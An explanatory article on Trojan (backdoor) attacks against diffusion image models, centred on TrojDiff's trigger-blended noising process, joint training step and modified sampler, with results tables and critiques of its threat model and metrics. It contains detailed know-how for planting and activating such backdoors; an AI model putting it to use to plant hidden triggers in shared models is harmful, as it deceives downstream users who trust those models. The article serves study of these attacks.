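# Trojan attacks on diffusion models

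## What a diffusion model does and what a Trojan changes

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In a Trojan attack (also called a backdoor attack), someone trains the network to generate what the attacker chose when its input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, while still generating ordinary images without it. The trigger can be in the starting noise, an input image or a text prompt.

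*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) describes three outcomes an attacker might want. In an In-D2D attack, the triggered model generates varied images of one class from its training data, such as horses. In an Out-D2D attack, it generates varied images of a class outside the normal training data, such as handwritten eights from a model trained on photographs. In a D2I attack, every triggered run produces the same image, which was Mickey Mouse in the paper's experiments.

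Trojans are a practical worry because developers often build on other people's models. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, point to open platforms such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can easily publish a manipulated model. Chen and colleagues add that some developers use generative models to make synthetic training data, so a Trojaned generator could also degrade the models trained on its output.

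### Adding noise and removing it

Most of the attacks start from DDPM, a design that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) got to produce high-quality images in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. One of its two halves, the forward process, involves no learning. It takes a training image x_0, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and adds Gaussian noise to it in T steps. Step t multiplies the previous image by √(1−β_t) and adds noise of variance β_t, where the β_t are small numbers fixed in advance. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000 and increased β_t linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02.

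Adding Gaussian noise repeatedly amounts to adding it once in a larger dose, so one formula gives the image at any step directly:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_t is the noisy image after t steps, and ε is noise from the standard Gaussian distribution N(0, I), so each pixel and colour channel gets an independent value drawn with mean 0 and variance 1. The product ᾱ_t = α_1·α_2·…·α_t, where α_t = 1−β_t, falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With the schedule above, ᾱ_T is about 0.00004, so the original image enters x_T with a weight of roughly 0.006 and the rest is noise.

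The reverse process is where the network comes in. The network, written ε_θ with θ for its weights, takes a noisy image and the step number and returns an estimate of the noise in it. Each round of training draws an image x_0 from the data set, a step t uniformly from 1 to T, and fresh noise ε. It mixes them by the formula above and then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where E is the average over images, steps and noise draws, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. One detail matters a good deal for Trojans: the images come from the data set, but the training code draws the noise itself.

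To generate an image, a sampler starts from x_T drawn from N(0, I), or clean noise, and works backwards. The DDPM sampler repeats

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) + σ_t · z

so that every step subtracts some of the predicted noise and then adds new random noise z, scaled by a preset σ_t. Only the last step adds none. All thousand steps have to run in order, and this is slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put the cost at around 20 hours for 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels on one graphics card.

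Their remedy, DDIM, keeps the trained network and changes only the sampler. The loss depends on how noisy x_t is relative to x_0 at each step, and not on how the steps hang together, so one set of weights can serve many different reverse processes. (Readers who go to the original should know that Song and colleagues write α_t for what Ho and colleagues call ᾱ_t.) The DDIM sampler first estimates the finished image,

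x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) / √ᾱ_t

and then moves to an earlier step s, which may be many steps away, by putting the predicted noise back at the lower level:

x_s = √ᾱ_s · x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_s) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

DDIM adds no fresh noise during sampling. A parameter η interpolates between the two methods, with η = 0 giving DDIM and η = 1 giving DDPM. DDIM's advantage appears when sampling uses few steps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, DDIM had a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 4.67 with 50 steps, compared with 8.01 for η = 1. With 10 steps, the scores were 13.36 and 41.07.

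For an attacker, the more interesting difference is that DDIM is deterministic, so the starting noise alone determines the image. Song and colleagues found that images generated from the same noise in 20 and 1000 steps usually share their main features. With DDPM, the same starting noise can lead to very different images because every step adds new randomness. A trigger hidden in x_T therefore affects a DDIM image more directly than a DDPM image, where its influence has to persist through a thousand rounds of added noise.

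### Trojans before diffusion models

Researchers first developed Trojans on image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the handwritten digits in the MNIST data set and added one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark. They gave the copies a chosen wrong label, added them to the training set and retrained the classifier. They did this for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the classifier failed to assign the attacker's label to digits with the bright pixel at most 0.09% of the time. In their tests, the attack worked when altered images made up 10% of the training set.

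The same method worked on a street-sign detector. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the Trojaned network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Retraining for a new task weakened the Trojan but did not remove it. After a user retrained the network on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones.

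The form of the training data makes this easy. A classifier learns from pairs of image and label, so an attacker who wants a certain pixel to mean "seven" can add images that contain the pixel and label them "seven". In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. In some training batches, they placed a coloured square in a corner of the input and trained the network to output a target they had chosen instead of the input. The error on triggered inputs was close to zero when the target was one fixed picture. When the target was the inverted input, the error on CelebA (a set of celebrity faces) was 0.0036, and the error on clean faces rose by only about 0.0004.

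Salem and colleagues also attacked generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator turns a vector of noise into an image in a single pass and a discriminator learns to tell its images from real ones. As a crude trigger, they set the last number in the noise vector to −100, a value that standard Gaussian noise will in practice never produce. They trained the generator against two discriminators, one for the normal data and one for the target images. For CIFAR-10 the target was cars, birds and planes, which makes this a forerunner of the In-D2D attack. Without the trigger, image quality stayed within about 2% of an untouched GAN's on all three data sets.

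*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) concentrates on GANs but defines deep generative models more generally. In its definition, a model is a map G from a space of latent samples to a space of data, trained so that G(Z) follows the data distribution when Z follows the sampling distribution. To plant a Trojan in such a model, an attacker only has to prescribe G's output for some chosen inputs.

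Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this does not carry over to diffusion models. One is that the diffusion loss contains no explicit pair of input and output. In training, the network receives a partly noised image and predicts the noise. It is never shown starting noise paired with a finished image, and the two are linked only after the sampler has run through all its steps. An attacker who wants noise containing the trigger to produce a horse must therefore specify what each intermediate stage should look like, which Chen and colleagues do by defining a second, shifted noising process.

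The other reason is that they take the input noise to lie approximately between −1 and 1, so simply adding a trigger would push it outside that range. This seems the weaker of the two reasons. About a third of the values in standard Gaussian noise already fall outside that range, and Ho and colleagues scale the images to it, not the noise. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho add the trigger to the noise without shrinking anything, and their attack, BadDiffusion, still works. A modest shift is evidently not a problem, though an extreme value like the −100 in the GAN attack might well be one for a network that expects inputs on a steady scale.

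### Two aims and their measures

Gu and colleagues gave the attacker two goals, which carry over almost unchanged to diffusion models. The model must pass whatever checks a user runs on it, and it must do what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Chou and colleagues call these goals high utility and high specificity. They describe a user who downloads a model, generates some images, computes a quality score and accepts the model if the score is close to the one the publisher advertised.

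That score is usually the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It runs real and generated images through a standard recognition network, summarises each set by the mean and spread of the resulting features, and measures how far apart the two summaries are. Poor image quality and lack of variety both raise it. Scores are comparable only within one set-up. For example, Ho and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Because FID combines quality and variety, Chen and colleagues also report precision and recall, which measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space that the training images occupy, and recall is the share of training images that fall within the region that the generated images occupy.

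None of these figures can reveal a Trojan, because the user computes all of them from clean noise. A good FID shows that a Trojaned model meets the attacker's first aim, but not whether it meets the second.

The measure for triggered output depends on the target. When the target is a single image, mean square error is enough. This is the average squared difference between the pixels of the generated image and those of the target. For the In-D2D and Out-D2D attacks, Chen and colleagues use two other measures. Attack precision is the share of triggered images that fall within the region of the target class. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share that a separate classifier assigns to the target class, so the classifier's mistakes affect it. ASR is therefore less reliable on CelebA than on handwritten digits, because their classifier was right 99.56% of the time on digits but only 80.24% on CelebA,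 where faces were sorted into eight classes by make-up, mouth and smile.

Neither attack precision nor ASR measures variety. A model that produced the same convincing horse ten thousand times would score perfectly on both, although the stated aim of an In-D2D attack is to generate images from the whole class. FID or recall on the triggered images would detect this collapse, and Salem and colleagues did use FID for the triggered output of their GANs. Chen and colleagues report recall only for images generated from clean noise. For the variety of triggered images, they rely on grids of samples, which look varied by eye.

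### How much the attacker controls

Papers on Trojans often speak of "poisoning", which suggests that the attacker only adds bad examples to a data set. Some attackers can do only that. They put altered images or captions where a developer will collect them, but have no control over what happens next. The developer then trains an ordinary model with ordinary code.

An attacker who trains and publishes the model can do much more, including changing the loss or the learning rate. Gu and colleagues also allow the attacker to set the weights by hand, as long as the network has the architecture the user asked for and passes the user's accuracy test. In this case, the user receives a finished network and may never see the training data.

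An attacker is in the strongest position with some control over generation as well. A trigger in the starting noise has no effect until someone feeds that noise to the model. BadDiffusion requires nothing else at this stage because it works with the ordinary DDPM sampler. TrojDiff also requires a Trojan sampler, which includes the trigger in its update formula, while ordinary users continue to run the standard sampler. Someone must therefore run the attacker's code on the Trojaned weights. A web service that generated its own noise and accepted only prompts from outsiders would give them no way to activate either attack.

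By this standard, the best-known attacks described as poisoning require the attacker to do more than alter data. *BadNets* names training set poisoning as its main technique, but in some runs Gu and colleagues also had to change the step size and batch size to make training converge. Chen and colleagues present TrojDiff as a study of "potential training data manipulations" but assume that the attacker controls training. Chou and colleagues report that a poison rate of 5% is sufficient. Their algorithm applies a different loss to the poisoned samples than to the clean ones, so the 5% is the share of samples that attackers treat differently in their own training run, not the share of a data set that an outsider would need to corrupt.

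The surveys also differ on whether an attacker needs to change the training objective as well as the data. Truong and colleagues describe attackers who do both. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists poisoned data sets and Trojaned third-party models as alternative sources of the problem, which implies that poisoned data could be enough on its own.

An attacker who can edit only the data set cannot place a trigger in the noise, because the training code draws the noise ε afresh in every round. Such an attacker has to hide the trigger in the images or the captions, and whether altered data alone can then produce a working Trojan is a separate question.

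## How TrojDiff trains a second generative process into one network

The attacker in TrojDiff runs the training and can therefore choose the noise as well as the images. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to add a second noising process, which turns the attacker's target images into noise that contains the trigger. The network learns to reverse both this process and the ordinary one with a single set of weights.

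### Noise that contains the trigger

The trigger δ is an image of the same size as the ones the model generates, with pixel values between −1 and 1. For most experiments, it is a picture of Hello Kitty. To make Trojan noise, the attacker blends the trigger with standard Gaussian noise ε:

x = (1−γ)·δ + γ·ε

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the blend is noise. Trojan noise follows the distribution N(μ, γ²I), where μ = (1−γ)·δ. Each pixel has its own mean, which depends on the trigger, and a standard deviation of γ instead of 1. Chen and colleagues use γ = 0.6, so the noise has a mean of 0.4 where the trigger is white and −0.4 where it is black, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both cases.

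Because the two weights add up to 1, Trojan noise stays on roughly the same scale as clean noise. At a white trigger pixel, about 17% of values fall outside −1 to 1, around half the share for clean noise. The trigger changes both the average and the spread of the noise. A network that receives the step number could learn how much noise to expect at that step, so the reduced spread is a clue to the Trojan noise, separate from the outline of Hello Kitty.

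### A noising process that ends in the trigger

In ordinary training, the noisy image at step t is a mixture of the original image x_0 and clean noise. Chen and colleagues keep the same mixing weights and put Trojan noise in the place of clean noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · (γε + μ)

Here x_0 is one of the target images, such as a horse. As t grows, the horse fades out and the trigger fades in. At the last step, the image is almost exactly Trojan noise. When γ = 1, the mean μ is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary one.

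This formula jumps from x_0 to x_t in one go. The DDPM sampler moves one step at a time, however, so the attacker also needs to know what a single noising step looks like. Chen and colleagues define it as

x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + k_t · μ + √(1−α_t) · γ · ε_t

where ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise and k_t sets how much of the trigger enters at step t. Finding k_t takes a little work, because every step also multiplies whatever the earlier steps added by √α_t. For the single steps to agree with the direct formula, the contributions that are left after t steps must add up to √(1−ᾱ_t):

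k_t + √α_t·k_{t−1} + √(α_t·α_{t−1})·k_{t−2} + … + √(α_t·…·α_2)·k_1 = √(1−ᾱ_t)

Chen and colleagues write that they could not find an analytic solution, so they solve the equation numerically, starting from t = 1 and computing each value from the earlier ones. They use the same noise schedule as Ho and colleagues, so k_1 = √β_1 = √0.0001 = 0.01. After two steps the total has to be 0.0148. The first contribution still accounts for 0.0100 of it, so k_2 ≈ 0.0048. At the next step, k_3 ≈ 0.0041.

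There is in fact a short solution. Everything after k_t on the left-hand side equals √α_t times the total required one step earlier, so

k_t = √(1−ᾱ_t) − √α_t · √(1−ᾱ_{t−1})

This gives the same values as the longer, step-by-step calculation that the attack uses. The values dip to about 0.003 within the first few dozen steps, then climb to about 0.010 at the end. They don't affect training, which uses only the direct formula, but the DDPM sampler later uses them to remove the trigger.

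### The joint training step

Chen and colleagues download a trained model and continue its training for 100,000 steps. Every step covers both generative processes.

When the In-D2D attack on CIFAR-10 uses horses as the target class, the training code draws a batch of labelled images with their step numbers and noise, and mixes all the images with the noise in the ordinary way. It then mixes the horse images with noise a second time, using the Trojan formula with the same t and ε. It joins the two sets of noisy images and updates the weights once to reduce the usual squared error in the predicted noise over the joined set. Since a tenth of CIFAR-10 images are horses, Trojan samples make up about 9% of the joined set on average. A batch with no horses gives an ordinary training step. Because ordinary training still includes the horses, the model can still generate them from clean noise, along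 with the other classes.

In the other two attacks, the targets do not occur in the training data and the code loads them separately. For Out-D2D, they are all the eights in the MNIST training set, and for D2I the one picture of Mickey Mouse. These images go through the Trojan process only, with step numbers and noise of their own. The extra batch is half the size of the ordinary one for the eights and apparently a tenth of it for Mickey Mouse. (The wording is ambiguous, but the stated reason is that a whole distribution is harder to learn than one image.)

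The loss has the same form as in ordinary training, with no extra term for the trigger. In a Trojan sample, the noise mixed into the image is γε + μ, but the network only has to predict ε. The attacker knows the constants γ and μ, so a sampler can compute γε + μ from ε and subtract it.

Deriving the loss from theory gives the same result. DDPM trains the network to match each of its backward steps to the correct step given x_0. For the Trojan process, both steps are Gaussian with the same variance, so the mismatch depends on the squared distance between their means divided by that variance. The means differ by a multiple of γ·(ε − ε_θ), and the variance is proportional to γ², so γ² cancels. This leaves the usual squared error, multiplied by the same factor as in ordinary training, which Ho and colleagues had already dropped. The same weights also work for DDIM, as they do in ordinary training.

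The network's extra task is to recognise from x_t and t which of the two processes produced its input, and to interpret the noise accordingly. Deng, Ye and Guo (2026), in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, see this as one case of a wider effect: a network that learns to predict noise also learns to exploit patterns in it. Their experiments use number sequences with hidden regularities instead of triggers. They replaced the images with random values to keep image content from interfering. If the noise is random too, the lowest possible error on these values is 0.184. Networks trained on patterned noise could get below this error when tested on noise of the same kind, but rose above it on truly random noise. A network trained on random noise did no better when the patterns appeared only at test time. That fits TrojDiff, where the network cannot use the trigger until training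 has paired it with the target. The comparison is only an analogy, because the experiments did not measure a Trojaned network.

### One pixel, worked through

A single pixel shows how the two processes differ. Suppose the trigger is white there (δ = 1) and γ = 0.6, so μ = 0.4, and the target image is dark grey (−0.5) at the same pixel. At the step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, around step 370 of 1000, the image has a weight of √0.25 = 0.5 and the noise has a weight of √0.75 ≈ 0.866.

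The ordinary process gives

x_t = 0.5·(−0.5) + 0.866·ε = −0.25 + 0.866·ε

and the Trojan process gives

x_t = 0.5·(−0.5) + 0.866·(0.6·ε + 0.4) ≈ 0.096 + 0.52·ε

The benign sample has mean −0.25 and standard deviation 0.87, while the Trojan sample has mean 0.096 and standard deviation 0.52. If ε is −1, the network's input is −1.12 for the benign sample and −0.42 for the Trojan sample, and the correct output is −1 for both.

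Now suppose that the network predicts ε perfectly on the Trojan sample and a sampler wants to estimate the finished pixel. The Trojan sampler subtracts the whole of the Trojan noise:

x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·(γ·ε_θ + μ) ) / √ᾱ_t = ( 0.096 + 0.52·ε − 0.52·ε − 0.346 ) / 0.5 = −0.5

This is the target value, whatever ε was. The ordinary sampler treats the same prediction as if clean noise had gone in:

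x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ ) / √ᾱ_t = ( 0.096 + 0.52·ε − 0.866·ε ) / 0.5 ≈ 0.19 − 0.69·ε

With ε = −1, the result is about 0.89, so a pixel that should be dark grey comes out nearly white. The ordinary formula never removes the trigger, and it removes too much random noise. In general, its error is (1−γ)·(δ−ε)·√((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t), which is zero only if the noise at that pixel equals the trigger. The last factor is even larger early in sampling, when ᾱ_t is close to zero.

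### The sampler that the attack needs

To get a complete Trojan sampler for DDPM, Chen and colleagues work out the correct backward step by Bayes' rule. Given x_t and x_0, the previous image x_{t−1} follows a Gaussian distribution with mean

[√α_t(1−ᾱ_{t−1})/(1−ᾱ_t)] · x_t + [√ᾱ_{t−1}·β_t/(1−ᾱ_t)] · x_0 + [(√(1−ᾱ_{t−1})·β_t − √α_t(1−ᾱ_{t−1})·k_t)/(1−ᾱ_t)] · μ

and variance γ²·β_t(1−ᾱ_{t−1})/(1−ᾱ_t). The terms in x_t and x_0 are the same as in ordinary DDPM. The third term is new, and so is the γ² in the variance.

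Subtracting the trigger term, √(1−ᾱ_t)·μ, from x_t leaves √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·γε, which is an ordinary noisy image with somewhat weaker noise. The Trojan sampler in effect takes an ordinary backward step on this remainder, then adds the trigger back at the slightly lower level for step t−1.

The sampler does not know x_0, so it uses the estimate x̂_0 from the worked example. With that put in, the long expression simplifies to

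x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − k_t·μ − γ·(1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) + γ·σ_t·z

This is the ordinary DDPM step with two changes. It subtracts k_t·μ, the amount of trigger that the matching noising step added, and it multiplies both the predicted noise and the fresh noise z by γ. (The paper's printed sampler mistakenly puts the third term inside the estimate of x_0, while the paper's derivation correctly puts it outside.) For DDIM, the sampler simply replaces ε_θ with γ·ε_θ + μ everywhere and does not use k_t.

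In *Advanced Topics in Diffusion Modeling*, Maurya, who was not on the original team, reimplemented the attack on MNIST for a university course, with the digit six as the target class and a white square as the trigger. Like TrojDiff, his code uses separate procedures for ordinary and Trojan sampling. In an informal check, most of the 100 images he generated with the Trojan sampler looked like sixes.

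The need for a second sampler fits poorly with the paper's description of the threat. Chen and colleagues write that the attacker hands the trained weights to a user "who will adopt the benign sampling procedure". That user never activates the Trojan, so someone else has to run the attacker's sampler.

The sampler would do little harm on the attacker's own computer, because the attacker could make pictures of horses or Mickey Mouse without a Trojan. The attack becomes a threat to others if the attacker distributes sampling code with the weights, or can change the code on a system that uses them. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) therefore describes TrojDiff as assuming access to the samplers as well as to training.

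It is unclear whether the Trojan would also work with the ordinary sampler. The one-pixel example covers only a single estimate. In a full run, each wrong step would also move the image away from anything the network saw in its Trojan training, so the final image is hard to predict. None of the paper's experiments feeds Trojan noise to the ordinary sampler, so all its success rates are for the weights and the modified sampler used together.

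This dependence comes from what the network learns to predict. If the attacker had trained it to output γε + μ for Trojan samples, the ordinary DDIM formula would recover the target exactly. BadDiffusion, which Chou and colleagues designed for the ordinary sampler, does change what the network learns to predict.

### Blended and patch triggers

Hello Kitty is a blend-based trigger, spread over the whole image at a constant strength. Chen and colleagues also test a patch-based trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner of the noise. The square is 10% of the image size.

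The same formulas cover both kinds of trigger if γ can vary from pixel to pixel. For the patch, δ is an all-white image and γ is a mask. Outside the square, γ is 1, so the trigger has no weight and the noise is clean. Inside the square, γ is 0.1, which gives each pixel a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The square looks white but still contains a little noise.

The two triggers give the network different signals. A blended trigger shifts every pixel slightly and lowers the spread of the noise everywhere, while a patch changes a few pixels a lot and leaves nearly all of the noise untouched. Training differs between the two only in the values of γ and μ used in the mixing formula. For a patch, the Trojan sampler needs the same mask so that it corrects only the pixels in the square and samples the rest as usual.

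### Why the trigger must keep some randomness

The experiments that vary γ show why the attack fails if the attacker uses the trigger at full strength, with no noise, to make the signal unmistakable.

Chen and colleagues tested the blended trigger with values of γ from 0.3 to 0.9 in the In-D2D attack on CIFAR-10. ASR was highest at 0.6, where it reached 90.1% with DDPM and 87.3% with DDIM. At 0.9, when only a tenth of the blend is Hello Kitty, ASR fell to 83.4% and 79.1%, and some of the generated images belonged to other classes. They attribute this to Trojan noise and clean noise overlapping so much at that value that the network has trouble distinguishing them.

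That is true of any single pixel but not of a whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, enough to estimate the spread of the starting noise to within one or two per cent, and at γ = 0.9 that spread differs from that of clean noise by ten per cent. Since the image contains enough information to separate the two, it seems more likely that such a faint cue is hard for the network to learn during training.

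At the other end, with γ = 0.3, traces of the trigger appear in the finished images. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of "random space for learning". They also conclude that the attack is fairly robust to γ, since attack precision and ASR vary little across the range. However, these scores are poorly suited to detecting leftover traces, because a horse with a faint Hello Kitty across it still counts as a success if the classifier labels it a horse.

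The results for the patch are clearer. Chen and colleagues compared their usual setting, γ = 0.1 inside the square, with γ = 0, which makes the square pure white. In the table, the first number in each cell is for γ = 0.1 and the second is for γ = 0. Higher attack precision and lower mean square error indicate a more successful attack.

| Model and data set | In-D2D, attack precision | Out-D2D, attack precision | D2I, mean square error |
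|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 72.7% → 73.2% | 75.3% → 40.1% | 0.000015 → 0.00243 |
| DDIM, CIFAR-10 | 76.9% → 72.4% | 64.7% → 28.1% | 0.000058 → 0.00353 |
| DDPM, CelebA | 82.1% → 78.4% | 73.3% → 43.8% | 0.000266 → 0.00223 |
| DDIM, CelebA | 78.6% → 74.3% | 68.8% → 39.7% | 0.000595 → 0.00226 |

Removing the last tenth of noise from one small square cuts the precision of the Out-D2D attack by about 30 percentage points or more in all four cases, but makes little difference to the In-D2D attack. The sample images for Out-D2D have a grey patch in the corner where the white square used to be.

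The sampler multiplies the network's prediction by γ, so when γ = 0 the network has no influence on the pixels in the square. This is more exact than Chen and colleagues' explanation that the model cannot turn fixed pixels into diverse outputs. Theirs cannot be the whole explanation, because the D2I attack doesn't require diverse outputs and its error on CIFAR-10 with DDPM still rises about 160-fold.

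What happens to those pixels then follows from arithmetic alone. Sampling starts with the value 1 in the square, and the first estimate of the finished pixel is

x̂_0 = ( 1 − √(1−ᾱ_T) ) / √ᾱ_T ≈ 0.003

Later steps do not change this estimate. Its value of 0.003 is mid-grey on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the estimate would be mid-grey for any set of weights.

This also explains the pattern in the table. Handwritten eights in MNIST have a black background, so a grey square in the corner stands out clearly. It stands out much less in a photograph of a horse. The Mickey Mouse figures can be checked with a calculation. If the square's sides are a tenth of the image's, it covers 36 of the 4,096 pixels in a CelebA-sized image. If that corner of the Mickey Mouse picture is plain white or black, the grey square alone would cause a mean squared error of about 0.0022 (with pixel values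 scaled from 0 to 1), compared with the reported errors of 0.00223 and 0.00226.

A small amount of noise lets the network influence the output again. With γ = 0.1, the first sampling step multiplies the predicted noise by about 16 when estimating the finished pixel, so a slight change in the prediction can turn grey into black. This is visible in the intermediate images from the Out-D2D attack, where the white square fades to grey and then to black.

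Patch size matters less. In the In-D2D attack on CIFAR-10 with DDIM, attack precision and ASR were much lower for a patch of size 1 than for any other size. A single pixel gives the network only three numbers, one for each colour channel. Larger patches caused no sharp decline, presumably because every pixel in them keeps a tenth of the usual noise. A large blended trigger at low γ and a large patch at γ = 0.1 are both strong signals, but both attacks depend on whether enough noise is left for the network to steer each pixel.

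### Training length and DDIM settings

The Trojan starts working rather suddenly during training. Chen and colleagues tracked the blended In-D2D attack on CIFAR-10, using DDIM to generate images. After 20,000 steps, ASR and attack precision were both 0%. After 50,000, ASR was 85.9% and attack precision was 76.2%. Both then improved slightly and levelled off at around 100,000 steps, the length used in the other experiments. Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 800,000 steps, so an attacker who starts from a finished model can plant a working Trojan in 50,000 steps, about a sixteenth of the original training.

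If the model had ignored the trigger at 20,000 steps and generated ordinary images, about one in ten would have been a horse, but the score was 0%. This suggests that the Trojan sampler was producing something other than normal pictures at that stage, which is plausible if the network did not yet respond to Trojan noise as the sampler's formula assumes. The result also shows that the modified sampler cannot produce the target without weights that have learned the second process.

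FID, precision and recall on clean noise stayed stable throughout the same run, both before and after the Trojan began to work.

DDIM settings have little effect on the attack. With 100 sampling steps, Chen and colleagues varied η from 0 (no fresh noise) to 1, and ASR stayed between 87.0% and 89.5%. The fresh noise does not remove the trigger's effect, probably because the Trojan sampler accounts for the trigger again at every step and scales down the fresh noise by γ.

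The number of sampling steps also made little difference to ASR, which ranged from 85.4% to 87.3% for runs of 10 to 1000 steps. Attack precision fell from 85.4% with 10 steps to 77.9% with 1000, although DDIM normally produces better images with more steps. One possible reason is that short runs produce smoother, more uniform horses, which lie safely within the region of the target class. Chance alone would not easily explain the differences, because the setting with η = 0 and 100 steps appears in both series of tests and its two attack precision scores, 80.0% and 78.9%, are only about one point apart.

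## TrojDiff's results for a chosen class, an outside distribution and a single image

An attacker using TrojDiff controls what the trigger produces by choosing which images go through the Trojan noising process. Chen and colleagues write q(x) for the distribution of ordinary training images and q̃(x) for the target distribution, which the triggered model should sample from. The In-D2D, Out-D2D and D2I attacks each use a different q̃.

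### The target distributions

For the In-D2D attack, q̃(x) = q(x | ŷ), where ŷ is a class in the ordinary training data. On CIFAR-10, ŷ is the horse class. On CelebA, it is the class of faces with heavy make-up, a slightly open mouth and a smile, the three attributes that split the data set most evenly. The attacker needs no new images, only labels for the existing ones. The models in these experiments take no class as input, so an ordinary user cannot request a horse, but the attacker can do so with the trigger.

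The formula for the Out-D2D attack is the same, except that ŷ lies outside the classes of q. In practice, q̃ is the distribution of one class in a second data set, which is the MNIST eights for both the CIFAR-10 and the CelebA models. The formula makes little sense if read literally, because q contains no images of class ŷ.

For the D2I attack, Chen and colleagues write q̃(x) = x_target, meaning the distribution puts all its probability on one image, the picture of Mickey Mouse.

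The network's task is very different in each case. It can already generate horses, so it only has to learn to do so when the trigger is present. Its original training included no handwritten digits, so it has to learn from the Trojan training both what an eight looks like and when to generate one. Mickey Mouse is also new to it, but it can memorise a single picture.

Chen and colleagues generated 50,000 images from clean noise to measure benign performance and 10,000 from Trojan noise to measure each attack. They used DDIM with 100 steps and added no fresh noise during sampling. They ran every experiment with both the blended Hello Kitty trigger and the white patch, and the tables below show the average of the two.

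### Ordinary images after the attack

The first table gives the FID (lower is better) of images generated from clean noise. "Downloaded" is the public model that the attack starts from. "Fine-tuned" is the same model after further training on only the ordinary data, at the same learning rate as the attack.

| Model and data set | Downloaded | Fine-tuned | In-D2D | Out-D2D | D2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
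| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 3.18 | 4.60 | 4.72 | 4.80 | 4.61 |
| DDIM, CIFAR-10 | 4.21 | 4.25 | 4.37 | 4.82 | 4.39 |
| DDPM, CelebA | 5.89 | 5.88 | 5.65 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| DDIM, CelebA | 6.27 | 6.29 | 6.08 | 6.28 | 6.40 |

The Trojaned models in the top row have an FID about 1.5 points higher than the downloaded model's, mostly because of the further training rather than the Trojan. Further training on clean data alone raises FID from 3.18 to 4.60, and the Trojan adds between 0.01 and 0.20.

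Chen and colleagues investigated why clean training made the model worse. They trained a CIFAR-10 model from scratch with the same open-source code for 800,000 steps, and its FID settled at 5.23, much worse than the downloaded model's 3.18. When they kept fine-tuning the downloaded model, its FID rose towards 5.23, and an attacked model's FID followed nearly the same curve. Training with this code evidently moves any model towards the FID the code reaches from scratch, so the cleanly fine-tuned model is the right baseline for isolating the Trojan's effect.

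This baseline does not suit every question, however. A user who believes that a file contains the well-known CIFAR-10 model, and who measures 4.7 where the published score is 3.18, has reason to be suspicious, whatever the cause. An attacker can avoid this suspicion by presenting the model as a new fine-tuned version and advertising its actual score. The choice of baseline matters only in the top row, because the downloaded and fine-tuned models differ by at most 0.04 in the other three.

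The separate results for each trigger give a clearer picture than the averages of how well the attack preserves benign performance. On CIFAR-10, 11 of the 12 Trojaned results are worse than the fine-tuned baseline, with the largest gap, 0.73, for the blended Out-D2D attack with DDIM. On CelebA, 8 of the 12 are better than the baseline, though there is no obvious reason a Trojan would cause an improvement. The two triggers also differ widely on CelebA. In the In-D2D attack with DDIM, FID is 5.40 for the blended trigger and 6.75 for the patch. All the comparisons in a row use the same fine-tuned model, so an unusually good or bad baseline would shift them all together. The results are compatible with a small loss in benign performance on CIFAR-10 and show no consistent loss on CelebA.

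Precision and recall agree with this. Averaged over the triggers, precision on clean noise never falls more than 0.2 percentage points below the fine-tuned baseline. The largest fall in recall is from 61.4% to 59.9%, in the In-D2D attack on CIFAR-10 with DDPM. Fine-tuning alone had already lowered recall by two points in that setting, from 63.4%. (One pair of figures is doubtful. The patch versions of the In-D2D and Out-D2D attacks have identical precision and identical recall to two decimal places in the CIFAR-10 results for DDPM, which looks like a copying error.)

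These measures summarise a whole set of images, so they could miss rare or mild side effects. If clean noise produced Mickey Mouse once in a thousand runs, the FID of 50,000 images would barely change. A modest surplus of horses among the ordinary images would also go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the target appears without the trigger, or the mix of classes among the ordinary images.

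### Does a distribution take more capacity than an image?

In the top row of the table, the D2I attack has the lowest FID of the three. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because turning noise into a whole distribution is harder than turning it into one image. A network has a fixed number of weights, so if it needs more of them to generate varied horses or eights when triggered, it has fewer left for ordinary images, and their quality drops.

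The other rows don't support this idea, though it is plausible. With DDIM on CIFAR-10, the In-D2D attack scores slightly better than D2I. On CelebA, with both samplers, D2I has the worst FID of the three attacks. The differences between outcomes are also smaller than some of the differences between the two triggers for the same outcome.

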